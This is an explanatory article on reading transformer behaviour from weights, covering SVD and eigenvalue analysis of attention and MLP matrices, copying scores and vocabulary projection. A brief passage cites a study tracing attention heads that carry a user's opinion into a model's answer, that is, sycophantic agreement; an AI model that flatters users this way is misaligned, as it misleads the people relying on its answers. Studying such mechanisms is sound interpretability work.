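# Reading what a transformer does from its weights: singular value and eigenvalue analysis of attention and MLP matrices

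## What do a transformer's weight matrices do, and what does a singular value decomposition show?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Given a stretch of text, it scores every possible next word or word fragment, mostly by multiplying vectors by matrices. The numbers in these matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same whatever text the model receives. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output. Researchers apply it to transformer weights hoping that people will be able to interpret the individual pieces.

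This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by the mechanisms inside it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the job into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. The first step is hard because obvious parts, such as single neurons and attention heads, tend to respond to several unrelated things. Decomposing the weight matrices is one way to look for better parts.

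Most other approaches start from activations, the vectors a model computes while processing a particular input. The possible inputs are unlimited, so someone has to choose which texts or images to run, and the findings depend on that choice. The weights are finite and fixed, so an analyst can examine all of them without a dataset. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) make this case in *From Weights to Concepts* for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. An earlier method, TextSpan, gave each attention head one overall description based on running a large image collection through CLIP, so any bias in the collection could affect the descriptions. Gentile and colleagues instead decomposed each head's weights and described each component separately, without using any images.

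Decomposing weights is also orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train an auxiliary network, according to *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*. But weights show only what a model would do with a given input, not how often, if ever, that input occurs.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model that researchers have used for much of this work, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The embedding matrix W_E has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the column for each token in the text. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each column has 768 numbers.

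The column is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information from one position to another, while MLP layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U multiplies the final vector to produce a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

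*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes two consequences of this design. First, each layer only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the layers have written, and one can study each contribution separately. Second, the stream has no preferred coordinates. If someone rotated the whole 768-dimensional space and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect the 417th number in the vector to mean anything, and whatever is meaningful in the stream has to be a direction. An SVD suits the stream because its directions rotate along with the space and its singular values stay the same.

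A normalisation step complicates the analysis by rescaling the stream before each layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues show that nearly all of this step can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The rest is division by a single number that varies from token to token, which changes the length of the vector a layer reads but not its direction.

### Attention heads and their two matrices

An attention layer contains several heads working in parallel, twelve in the smallest GPT-2. Textbooks usually describe the layer as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large output matrix. Equivalently, the matrix can be split into one block per head, and each head then adds its own output to the stream independently, so an analyst can study heads one at a time.

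Consider one head acting at position s and drawing on positions t, which in a language model are s itself and the positions before it. The head multiplies the stream vector x_t at each of those positions by a value matrix W_V, which shrinks 768 numbers to 64. It averages the results, giving position t a proportion A_st of the total. Then an output matrix W_O expands the average from 64 numbers back to 768, ready to join the stream at position s. Written out, the head's output at s is

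W_O (Σ_t A_st W_V x_t) = Σ_t A_st (W_O W_V) x_t.

The proportions A_st are ordinary numbers, so we can move them outside the matrices, which leaves the product W_O W_V. This product, called the OV matrix, is the linear map from what the head reads at an attended token to what it writes.

The proportions come from two further matrices. The head computes a query W_Q x_s for the token that is attending and a key W_K x_t for each token it might attend to, again with 64 numbers apiece. The score for the pair is the dot product of query and key:

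(W_Q x_s)^T (W_K x_t) = x_s^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_t.

The head divides the scores by a constant (8 in GPT-2, the square root of 64), and softmax turns them into proportions that add up to one. The product W_Q^T W_K, called the QK matrix, takes one vector from each of two tokens and returns a single number.

The QK matrix determines which positions a head attends to, and the OV matrix determines what information it moves from them. In an example that Gentile and colleagues give for an image model, the attention proportions determine that information flows from an image patch showing an apple, and the OV matrix determines that the information is redness. Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two matrices separately with a thought experiment in which they run an attention-only model, record all its attention proportions, and then run it again with those proportions frozen. If normalisation is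 ignored, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, and the OV matrices make up that function.

Both matrices are 768 by 768, matching the width of the residual stream, so each has 589,824 entries. The OV matrix, however, first reduces its input to 64 numbers, so its rank, the number of independent directions its output can take, is at most 64. At least 704 of the 768 input dimensions therefore have no effect on its output, and the head can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream. The QK matrix has the same rank limit. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) uses this limit in searching for the channels through which heads pass information to one another, because it leaves a manageable 64 candidates per matrix. The architecture sets the limit, so a trained head may use fewer than 64 directions but never more.

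The products are also better to study than the separate factors. Multiplying W_O on the right by an invertible 64-by-64 matrix and W_V on the left by its inverse changes both factors but not their product, so the head behaves exactly as before. In *SVD-Attention*, Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point against compression methods that decompose the query and key matrices separately, since only their product reaches the softmax.

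Many newer models, including Llama 2, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position in the text. The attention score then also depends on the distance between the two tokens, so QK has a different matrix for each distance. W_Q^T W_K is the matrix for distance zero. Sanyal and colleagues show that each of these matrices still has rank at most the head dimension. The rotation does not affect the OV matrix.

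### MLP layers and the vocabulary matrices

An MLP layer computes W_out f(W_in x). The input matrix W_in maps the 768 numbers of the stream to 3,072 hidden neurons, the function f acts on each neuron separately, and the output matrix W_out maps the neurons back to the stream. In GPT-2, f is the GELU, a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and maps negative ones to nearly zero. Because f is applied between the two matrices, they can't be multiplied into one matrix as W_O and W_V can, so an analyst has to decompose each separately. Neither matrix has a 64-number bottleneck, so each can have rank up to 768.

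Real models also add constant vectors, called biases, at several of these steps. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, handle them by appending a 1 to the input and a row to the matrix. The same decomposition then applies to both attention and MLP layers.

The embedding matrix W_E and the unembedding matrix W_U relate the other weight matrices to tokens. Their product W_U W_E describes what a model with no layers would predict from the present token alone. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" often follows "Barack". Placing a head's OV matrix between the two gives W_U W_O W_V W_E, a table whose entries give how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another through the direct path to the output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table for a single head has 2.5 billion entries,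 too many to read. Elhage and colleagues searched such tables for their largest entries and found interesting behaviour, but they suspected that the right matrix decomposition would summarise the tables better.

### The singular value decomposition

Any real matrix M, square or not, can take the form

M = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + … + σ_r u_r v_r^T,

where r is the rank of M. The vectors v_i all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the same holds for the vectors u_i. The singular values σ_i are positive numbers in descending order. Each term is a matrix of rank one. Multiplying an input x by M gives

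M x = Σ_i σ_i (v_i^T x) u_i,

and from this one can read off what each term does. The dot product v_i^T x measures how much of the direction v_i the input contains. The term multiplies that amount by σ_i and writes the result along u_i. Detect v_i, multiply by σ_i, write u_i. For this reason v_i, the right singular vector, goes by the name of read direction in what follows, and u_i, the left singular vector, by the name of write direction. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* uses the terms "detector" and "effector" for the same pair.

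One way to see where the directions come from is to build them in order. Among all inputs of length one, find the one that M stretches the most. That input is v_1, the length of the output is σ_1, and the direction of the output is u_1. Then repeat the search among inputs perpendicular to v_1, and continue until M sends everything that is left to zero. The write directions come out perpendicular to each other without anyone having to require it. As a result the terms do not get in each other's way: an input along v_1 sets off the first term and no other, and nothing that the second term writes can cancel what the first has written. (Flipping the signs of u_i and v_i together changes nothing, which is one of several arbitrary choices in a decomposition.)

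A small example shows the mechanics. Let M have rows (0, 3) and (1, 0). It turns the input (a, b) into (3b, a). Its decomposition has two terms:

- σ_1 = 3, with v_1 = (0, 1) and u_1 = (1, 0). This term reads the second coordinate and writes the first, with gain 3.
- σ_2 = 1, with v_2 = (1, 0) and u_2 = (0, 1). This term reads the first coordinate and writes the second, with gain 1.

For the input (2, 5), the first term reads the 5 in the second coordinate and writes 15 into the first. The second term reads the 2 in the first coordinate and writes 2 into the second, so the output is (15, 2). Each term reads from one direction and writes to another, and the SVD lists these directions separately. The matrix's eigenvalues, √3 and −√3, do not appear in the SVD because eigenvalues give the scaling along directions that a matrix maps back onto themselves.

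For a QK matrix the reading changes, since a QK matrix writes nothing. Its decomposition gives

x_s^T M x_t = Σ_i σ_i (u_i^T x_s)(v_i^T x_t).

In a QK matrix, u_i is on the query side and measures something in the token that is attending, while v_i is on the key side and measures something in the token that might receive attention. The term multiplies the two measurements and adds the result to the score. If the small matrix above were a QK matrix, a token with vector (1, 0) would give a score of 3 to a token with vector (0, 1), and the score in the opposite direction would be 1. A term raises the score when both measurements are positive or both are negative, so each pair of directions can express two different matches.

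For the four matrices of a GPT-2 layer, the two sides of each decomposition are as follows.

| Matrix | Shape | Rank at most | v_i | u_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OV (one head) | 768 × 768 | 64 | direction read at the attended token | direction written at the attending token |
| QK (one head) | 768 × 768 | 64 | direction on the key side | direction on the query side |
| W_in | 3,072 × 768 | 768 | direction read from the stream | pattern across the neurons |
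| W_out | 768 × 3,072 | 768 | pattern across the neurons | direction written to the stream |

Only directions in the residual stream can be mapped directly to tokens through W_E or W_U. The OV and QK matrices have such directions on both sides, while each MLP matrix has them on only one side.

Analysts usually begin with the first few terms of the decomposition because keeping the k largest terms and dropping the rest gives the closest matrix of rank k to the original. This result, the Eckart–Young theorem, holds for two measures of error. One is the largest error the shortened matrix can make on an input of length one, which equals σ_{k+1}, the first singular value left out. The other is the sum of squared differences between entries, which equals the sum of the squares of all the omitted singular values. Cutting the small example down to its first term leaves the rows (0, 3) and (0, 0),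 which turn (2, 5) into (15, 0) instead of (15, 2), and the error on any input of length one is at most 1. However, the theorem treats every input direction as equally likely, and the vectors in a working model are far from evenly spread across directions, so a large singular value alone is not evidence that a direction matters.

### Features and superposition

Whether the pieces of a singular value decomposition mean anything depends on how the model stores information. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction and uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed this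 idea in small artificial networks. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if a model stores more features than that, some must overlap, and a readout of one then picks up traces of others.

The residual stream may well be crowded. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1.

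A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the best-known tool for this situation, is a network that learns from activations to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, which can be much longer than the number of dimensions. An SVD of a GPT-2 head, however, returns at most 64 pairs of input and output directions. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. If the head handles more than 64 features, some pairs must combine more than one feature.

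### Left, right and the direction of multiplication

Everything above treats vectors as columns, with the matrix on the left, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues do. Many papers and much of the software treat vectors as rows, with the matrix on the right. The map is the same, but the stored matrix is transposed, so its left and right singular vectors are swapped. In the row convention, the matrix in the small example has rows (0, 1) and (3, 0), and its read direction is the left singular vector.

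Gentile and colleagues use the row convention, so in their paper the left singular vector is what a head reads and the right one is what it writes. Merullo and colleagues mention in a footnote that the matrix they call OV is really VO, because TransformerLens, the software library they use, multiplies from the right. Someone who follows such a paper but takes the right singular vectors of a matrix in the column convention will get what the head reads and mistake it for what the head writes.

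The problem mostly doesn't affect the QK matrix. Sanyal et al. and Ahmad et al. use row vectors and write it as W_Q W_K^T, but their W_Q and W_K are the transposes of the ones used here, so the product is the same matrix as W_Q^T W_K. The left singular vectors belong to the query in either convention.

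## How do eigenvalues show whether a head copies?

Elhage and colleagues wanted to summarise each head's table of 2.5 billion entries in one number. They began with copying, which was very common in the tables they searched. A head copies when attending to a token raises that token's own logit, so a name that appeared earlier in a text becomes more likely to appear again. A copying head's output therefore roughly matches its input, and eigenvalues are the standard tool for finding vectors that a matrix maps to multiples of themselves.

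An eigenvector of a square matrix M is a vector x that M only rescales, so that M x = λ x, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. For a head, M is the token-to-token matrix W_U W_O W_V W_E. The vector x lists an amount for each token in the vocabulary, and M x lists the resulting changes in the logits. If λ is positive, attending to the mixture of tokens in x raises the logits of that same mixture.

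Very roughly, x is a set of tokens that raise each other's probability, such as all plural words, or one word with and without a capital letter. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so there are two sets, for example singular and plural words. Each set raises the logits of its own members and lowers those of the other. If λ is negative, each set lowers the logits of its own members and raises those of the other.

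### Computing the score

Because the OV matrix has rank at most 64, the full table has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. We can find them without building the table, because AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues for any matrices A and B that can be multiplied in both orders. If AB x = λ x with λ ≠ 0, multiplying both sides by B gives BA (Bx) = λ (Bx), so Bx is an eigenvector of BA with the same eigenvalue. When A is W_U W_O and B is W_V W_E, AB is the full table and BA is W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is only 64 by 64.

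The copying score combines the eigenvalues into one number:

score = Σ_i λ_i / Σ_i |λ_i|.

Some eigenvalues are usually complex, which means the matrix rotates certain directions as well as stretching them. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi. The imaginary parts cancel in the numerator, so a pair adds 2a to the numerator and 2√(a² + b²) to the denominator. The larger b is relative to a, the closer the pair pulls the score to zero. The score is 1 only if every nonzero eigenvalue is real and positive, and −1 only if every one is real and negative.

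A random matrix should score close to 0, because its eigenvalues are as likely to be negative as positive. Elhage and colleagues found this pattern in their models' OV circuits before training. After training, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model without MLP layers were copying to a significant degree by this measure, and inspecting the tables led to the same conclusion.

They also used the score to test their explanation of induction heads in a two-layer model. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copies it. If this explanation is right, the OV circuit should have positive eigenvalues because it copies, and the part of the QK circuit that compares the current token with earlier ones should have them because it matches a token with itself. All the induction heads scored very high on both. The researchers had selected these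 heads because of their strong interaction with a first-layer head, but a strong interaction could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

### Eigenvalues and singular values

The small matrix M from the previous section, with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0), can serve as the table of a head in a model with a two-word vocabulary, "hot" and "cold". Each column gives the effect of attending to one word. Attending to "hot" raises the logit of "cold" by 1, and attending to "cold" raises the logit of "hot" by 3. Attending to either word leaves that word's own logit unchanged.

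The eigenvector for M's positive eigenvalue, √3, is (√3, 1). It is a mixture of both words, and M enlarges it. The eigenvector for −√3 is (√3, −1), which contrasts "hot" with "cold", and M reverses it. The eigenvalues add up to zero, so the copying score is 0.

Two other heads have the same singular values as M, 3 and 1, but different copying scores. The first has 3 and 1 on the diagonal of its table and zeros elsewhere, so each word raises its own logit and the copying score is 1. The second has −3 and −1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each word lowers its own logit and the score is −1. Singular values don't distinguish these heads because they measure only how strongly a matrix acts, whereas eigenvalues show whether the matrix turns an input into a multiple of itself, and with which sign.

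The two decompositions are still connected. The eigenvalues of any square matrix add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. In terms of the SVD, the trace is

Σ_i λ_i = Σ_i σ_i (u_i · v_i),

so each singular value counts in proportion to how closely its write direction agrees with its read direction. In M the two are perpendicular for both terms, and the sum is zero. An analyst who has only the list of singular values can't recover this information, but one who also has the singular vectors can. The comparison only makes sense when a matrix reads from and writes to the same space. W_in and W_out are not even square and have no eigenvalues, although a bilinear type of MLP layer does allow an eigendecomposition.

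Reordering a matrix product, the shortcut for eigenvalues, doesn't work for singular values. If A is the column (1, 0) and B is the row (0, 1), then AB is a 2-by-2 matrix with one singular value of 1, while BA is the number 0. Elhage and colleagues mistakenly reordered the product in their code for measuring how much each second-layer head reads from each first-layer head, which used a matrix norm that depends on singular values. The correction changed one diagram, which then showed more interaction between heads than they had reported, including two induction heads that also relied on a head attending to the last several tokens.

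### Where the score can mislead

A high score doesn't guarantee that the head copies every token. For example, a table with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it has a perfect score of 1. But attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1. Attending to the second token raises its own logit by 4, so the sum of the two effects is still positive.

This can happen because eigenvectors, unlike singular vectors, need not be perpendicular. The eigenvectors here are (1, 1) and (2, 3), only about 11 degrees apart. The first token is (1, 0), which equals 3 times (1, 1) minus (2, 3). The matrix leaves the first part unchanged and doubles the second, which gives (−1, −3), so the token's diagonal entry is −1. A head's table need not be symmetric, but if it were, its eigenvectors could be chosen perpendicular and positive eigenvalues would rule out a negative diagonal entry.

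Elhage and colleagues mention such cases and describe positive eigenvalues as evidence of "copying on average". *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) raises a related problem for the matrix of attention proportions. When eigenvectors are not perpendicular, eigenvalues determine only what happens after a matrix has acted many times. A head applies its OV matrix once at each position, so the long-run behaviour is of little help.

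Elhage and colleagues also considered tests that stay closer to individual tokens. One looks directly at the diagonal. Another counts how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, or at least puts it among the few that rise most. These tests also pointed to copying in their models, but none settles what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, but not the words themselves. This information helps the model choose the right pronoun or verb form.

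*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the test as counting the positive real eigenvalues. A count ignores their size, and it is uninformative for one related matrix, the symmetric part of the QK matrix (the average of the matrix and its transpose). *The self hating attention head* studies a GPT-2 head that connects similar words, such as "cat" and "dog", but suppresses attention from a token to itself. It attributes the suppression to negative eigenvalues in this symmetric part. Of the 64 largest eigenvalues by absolute value, 33 were negative.

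But O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, found that exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues of this symmetric part were negative in all 9,512 heads of fourteen models. He proved that this follows from the way attention heads are built. The symmetric part can be written as

¼ (W_Q + W_K)^T (W_Q + W_K) − ¼ (W_Q − W_K)^T (W_Q − W_K).

For almost any choice of weights, a head with dimension 64 gets 64 positive eigenvalues from the first term and 64 negative ones from the second. The number of negative eigenvalues therefore can't explain why one head suppresses self-attention and another doesn't, but their sizes differ between heads and might explain it.

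### Heads with known roles

Researchers can check the score against heads whose function they have worked out by other means. The table below gives the results for idealised heads that do one thing perfectly, with every change in a logit equal to 1 or −1.

| Effect of attending to a token | Singular values | Eigenvalues | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| raises the same token | all 1 | all 1 | 1 |
| lowers the same token | all 1 | all −1 | −1 |
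| raises its opposite ("hot" to "cold") | all 1 | half 1, half −1 | 0 |
| raises the next day of the week | all 1 | seven points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 | 0 |
| raises the next letter, with nothing after Z | 25 ones and a zero | all 0 | undefined |

The second row corresponds to copy suppression. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10 of the smallest GPT-2. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". They computed the head's token-to-token table using the output of the first MLP layer instead of the raw embedding, a choice that also matters for other analyses of weights. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own entry was among the ten most negative in its column of about 50,000.

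McDougall and colleagues did not report eigenvalues. But the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so their sum is almost certainly negative, and so is the score. The diagonal doesn't give the eigenvalues' absolute values, so we can't tell from it how close the score is to −1.

The head behaves much the same way on real text. In 78.24% of cases where it paid substantial attention to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. The most suppressed token was often a close relative of the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons", as one would expect if the eigenvectors cover groups of related words. McDougall and colleagues also tested keeping only the part of the head's output that lowers the attended token's logit. By their measure, this preserved 81.1% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

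A strongly negative eigenvalue alone can't show whether a head suppresses a word or replaces it with its opposite. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* reports heads that turn "hot" into "cold" or "true" into "false" in 11 of 13 models with up to 3 billion parameters. The best of these heads in Pythia-1b, an openly available research model, gave the listed opposite for just over 60% of 108 words. In nearly all the top-scoring heads, the largest eigenvalues had negative real parts and almost no imaginary part. The post's explanation is that these eigenvalues reverse the contrast between the two words, while others may preserve what the words have in common, as in the "hot" and "cold" example above. Attempts to confirm this by manipulating the reversed directions gave inconclusive results.

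Successor heads are even harder to recognise from the score. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second" in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They called a head a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens in their list, it raised the correct next item more than any other item in the same sequence. They identified these heads from the table entries and reported no eigenvalues, but the idealised cases show what eigenvalues to expect.

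For the days of the week, applying the matrix seven times leads back to the starting day, so its eigenvalues are the seven complex numbers whose seventh power is 1, and they add up to zero. For the alphabet, which Gould and colleagues did not treat as a cycle, repeated steps eventually run past Z and produce nothing, so every eigenvalue is zero even though 25 singular values equal 1. Real successor heads are messier, and the one that Gould and colleagues studied most closely also completes acronyms and favours later items in a sequence over earlier ones. But it hardly ever copied in the cases where it contributed most to the correct prediction. A score near zero would fit such a head and a random matrix equally well.

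### The test in recent work

Researchers still use the eigenvalue score on small models. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a one-layer model with two heads and a vocabulary of eight tokens to pick whichever of two names had appeared only once. The model learned the task perfectly. One head's OV eigenvalues marked it as a copying head. Half of the other head's eigenvalues were real and positive, and the rest were complex with negative real parts. This fits Adhikari's separate analysis of the outputs, in which one head supports both names and the other favours the correct name over the wrong one, so support for the wrong name roughly cancels.

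Recent studies of larger models have measured copying by running them. *Direct logit attribution* multiplies a head's output by W_U to find how much the head adds to a token's logit. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) applied this method to Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on 200 sequences of 50 random tokens, each repeated once, and scored heads by how much they supported the correct repeated token. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used a similar score on the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and showed that ten heads carrying a user's opinion to the answer were not ordinary copying heads.

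This approach uses the vectors that actually reach a head, which in a deep model can be very different from the token embeddings that the eigenvalue test assumes. But the result depends on the chosen text, and random repeated tokens are unusual text.

Language models have also begun to do this eigenvalue analysis. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small character-level language models and asked it to find the copying heads without running the models. Claude multiplied out the OV and QK matrices for each head and computed their eigenvalues. In all 15 attempts, its answer included the head that Kundu had measured as copying, but it also named heads that do not copy.

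## How is a direction in the weights turned into words?

The individual numbers in a singular vector have no meaning on their own, but every token also has a vector in the same space, so an analyst can score all the tokens against a direction and list the highest and lowest. This is called vocabulary projection. Both ends of the list matter because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Different choices of token vectors can produce different words for the same direction.

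### Write directions and read directions

Write directions are the simpler case. If a head adds a small amount of its write direction u to the residual stream and nothing later interferes, the logits change in proportion to W_U u, where W_U is the unembedding matrix. Sorting the vocabulary by the entries of W_U u, from highest to lowest, lists the tokens that u promotes at the top and those it suppresses at the bottom.

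For a read direction v, there are three candidates:

- **The embedding matrix, W_E^T v.** This measures how strongly v responds to each token's embedding. It suits the first layer, where the stream contains little besides the embedding and information about position.
- **The embeddings after the first MLP layer.** This suits later layers, which read the stream after the first MLP has added to it. Both McDougall and colleagues and Gould and colleagues used this version for their token-to-token tables.
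- **The unembedding matrix, W_U v.** This suits late layers, where the stream already contains much of the model's prediction, and v may detect that the model is about to predict a certain word.

In a model with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, W_U is the transpose of W_E, so the first and third maps give the same list. The list is still ambiguous. If "Paris" is at the top, the direction might respond to the word "Paris" in the text or to a prediction that "Paris" comes next.

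Tying also makes the first MLP more important. The direct path from input to output, W_U W_E, becomes W_E^T W_E, which is symmetric, so it must raise the logit of "Barack" after "Obama" exactly as much as that of "Obama" after "Barack". Real text is not symmetric, so some layer has to correct for this, and the first MLP can do so before later layers process the token.

Many models, including Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B, have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Elhage and colleagues warn that, despite its name, we shouldn't expect the unembedding to undo the embedding, because W_U W_E is best used to predict the next token. To see the consequence, suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream and four tokens, and we want to label the read direction v = (1, 0).

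| Token | Embedding | Unembedding | Score with W_E | Score with W_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | (3, 0) | (0, −1) | 3 | 0 |
| Obama | (1, −1) | (3, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| New | (0, 3) | (−1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| York | (−1, 1) | (0, 3) | −1 | 0 |

The direction's top token is "Barack" under the embedding matrix and "Obama" under the unembedding matrix. Both are correct, because the direction responds most to the word "Barack", and a residual stream vector that points along it predicts "Obama". "Barack" is the better label for a head in the first layer, while "Obama" may be better for a head near the output.

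### Reading all the weights in one vocabulary

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended vocabulary projection to every type of weight matrix, working mostly with GPT-2 medium. To justify projecting read directions, they treat the residual stream as a sum of updates, each representing a concept that a list of related tokens can express. On this view, a read direction detects concepts, and scoring it against every token shows which ones activate it.

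For each head, Dar and colleagues looked at the 50 token pairs with the largest entries in its token-to-token table. One head connects a word's first letter with its last fragment, as in "G" and "vernment". Others connect singular and plural nouns, or words that form a phrase, such as "on" and "behalf". They chose these heads by hand, so the examples don't show how common such patterns are.

To test whether the token scores capture something real, Dar and colleagues compared pairs of BERT models, an older type of language model, that differed only in their random starting weights. When they compared the weights through token scores, each layer in one model tended to match the same layer in the other. The matches looked random when they compared the weights directly. This makes sense because each model can arrange its stream differently, but both use the same vocabulary.

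They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on film reviews and projected the changes in its weights. The results often included words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This happened for the query, key, value and MLP input weights, which read from the stream, but not for the attention and MLP output weights, which write to it. One might expect the reverse, because the map has a more direct justification for write directions.

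### Transpose or pseudoinverse

There is a more exact way to express a read direction in terms of logits. Let W_U^+ be the pseudoinverse of W_U, the matrix that recovers a stream vector from its complete list of logits, so that W_U^+ W_U x = x. Then

v^T x = ((W_U^+)^T v)^T (W_U x).

The vector (W_U^+)^T v gives each token a weight, and the sum of the logits multiplied by these weights is exactly what v reads from the residual stream. The usual projection, W_U v, approximates this vector up to an overall scale, and matches it up to that scale when the token vectors spread equally in all directions. Otherwise, W_U v emphasises the directions in which the token vectors vary most, while the pseudoinverse emphasises those in which they vary least.

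In the table above for the four-token model, the unembedding vectors spread equally in both directions, so the maps agree. If we triple the second coordinate of every unembedding vector, York's becomes (0, 9) and Barack's becomes (0, −3). For v = (2, 1), the usual projection then gives "York" 9 and "Obama" 6. The pseudoinverse gives "Obama" 0.6 and "York" only 0.1, because a small movement in the second coordinate changes York's logit a lot.

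The pseudoinverse is exact over the full vocabulary but a poor choice for making a short list of tokens. Dar and colleagues drew random pairs of vectors, translated one vector in each pair with the embedding matrix and the other with a candidate inverse, and kept only the 1,000 largest entries of each. They then compared the product of these shortened lists with the product of the original vectors. The average similarity was 0.83 for the transpose and 0.10 for the pseudoinverse. The pseudoinverse apparently spreads most of the information over thousands of tokens, too many for a person to read. Its advantage returns when the list is long enough.

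Turning words back into a direction, for example to search a model's weights for a topic, is a different problem. Adding the embeddings of the chosen tokens counts any shared component once for each token. The pseudoinverse instead finds the direction whose logits come closest to the desired ones. In early tests on GPT-2, it worked significantly better than the plain embeddings.

Translating a singular vector into tokens and back loses much of the vector. When a vector's own top tokens served as the search query, the recovered direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original. Two random directions in a space of about a thousand dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.03, so the tokens do carry information about the direction. But a similarity of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the vector's squared length, so a coherent list of tokens can describe a direction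 correctly and still omit most of it.

*Rethinking Weight Tying* (2026) also uses the pseudoinverse to map output tokens back into the model's hidden space. Dar and colleagues used the pseudoinverse to pass stream vectors from GPT-2 medium into the last three layers of a smaller GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. With no further training, 3 of 11 attempts reached roughly 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

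### Normalisation, averages and unusual tokens

Before the unembedding, the model normalises the stream one last time. It divides the vector by a measure of its length and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called the gain. (GPT-2 first subtracts the average of the coordinates.) The division scales every token's score by the same factor, but the gain can change the tokens' order. In the original four-token model, the write direction (2, 1) gives "Obama" 6 and "York" 3. If the final gain triples the second coordinate, the scores become 6 and 9, and "York" comes first.

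Dar and colleagues left out the normalisation when projecting weights because the results in GPT-2 looked good without it. In other models this could be a serious mistake. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that the weights of the final normalisation (its gain) range from −1.10 to 81.50 in a Gemma-2 model. Gemma-2 adds 1 to each weight before multiplying, so the normalisation multiplies one coordinate by 82.50 and another by −0.10. The projection of a write direction should include the gain in any model that has one.

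Another common step is to subtract the average token vector from each token's vector. When tokens are scored by their dot product with a single direction, this shifts every score by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. Such a shift doesn't affect the output of softmax either, so the model's predictions stay the same. But subtraction matters when comparing or combining token vectors. Dar and colleagues found that it gave better results when they averaged several words to search for a topic. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) also uses the average vector to find tokens that lie mostly within the whole subspace a head reads from or writes to. This avoids labelling individual directions, but it doesn't distinguish promotion from suppression.

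The dot product of a direction with W_U gives the change in each token's logit, which is larger for tokens with long vectors. Cosine similarity ignores length and shows which token vectors point most nearly in the same direction. It also suits read directions in the first layer better, because the normalisation before that layer gives all inputs the same length.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, warn that the largest entries in a head's token-to-token table may belong to tokens with long embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, correcting for this by first choosing the tokens each head amplifies most relative to their embedding length produced almost entirely different token pairs.

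Token frequency also affects the word lists. Training updates the vectors of common and rare tokens very differently, so part of the variation between token vectors reflects frequency instead of meaning. A direction that partly reflects frequency can produce a list of common words or strange ones. In Dar and colleagues' published lists, "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" appears among ordinary phrases such as "of course". For some heads, they kept only pairs whose tokens both occur in a collection of film reviews, which removes such strings but also makes the lists look cleaner than they were.

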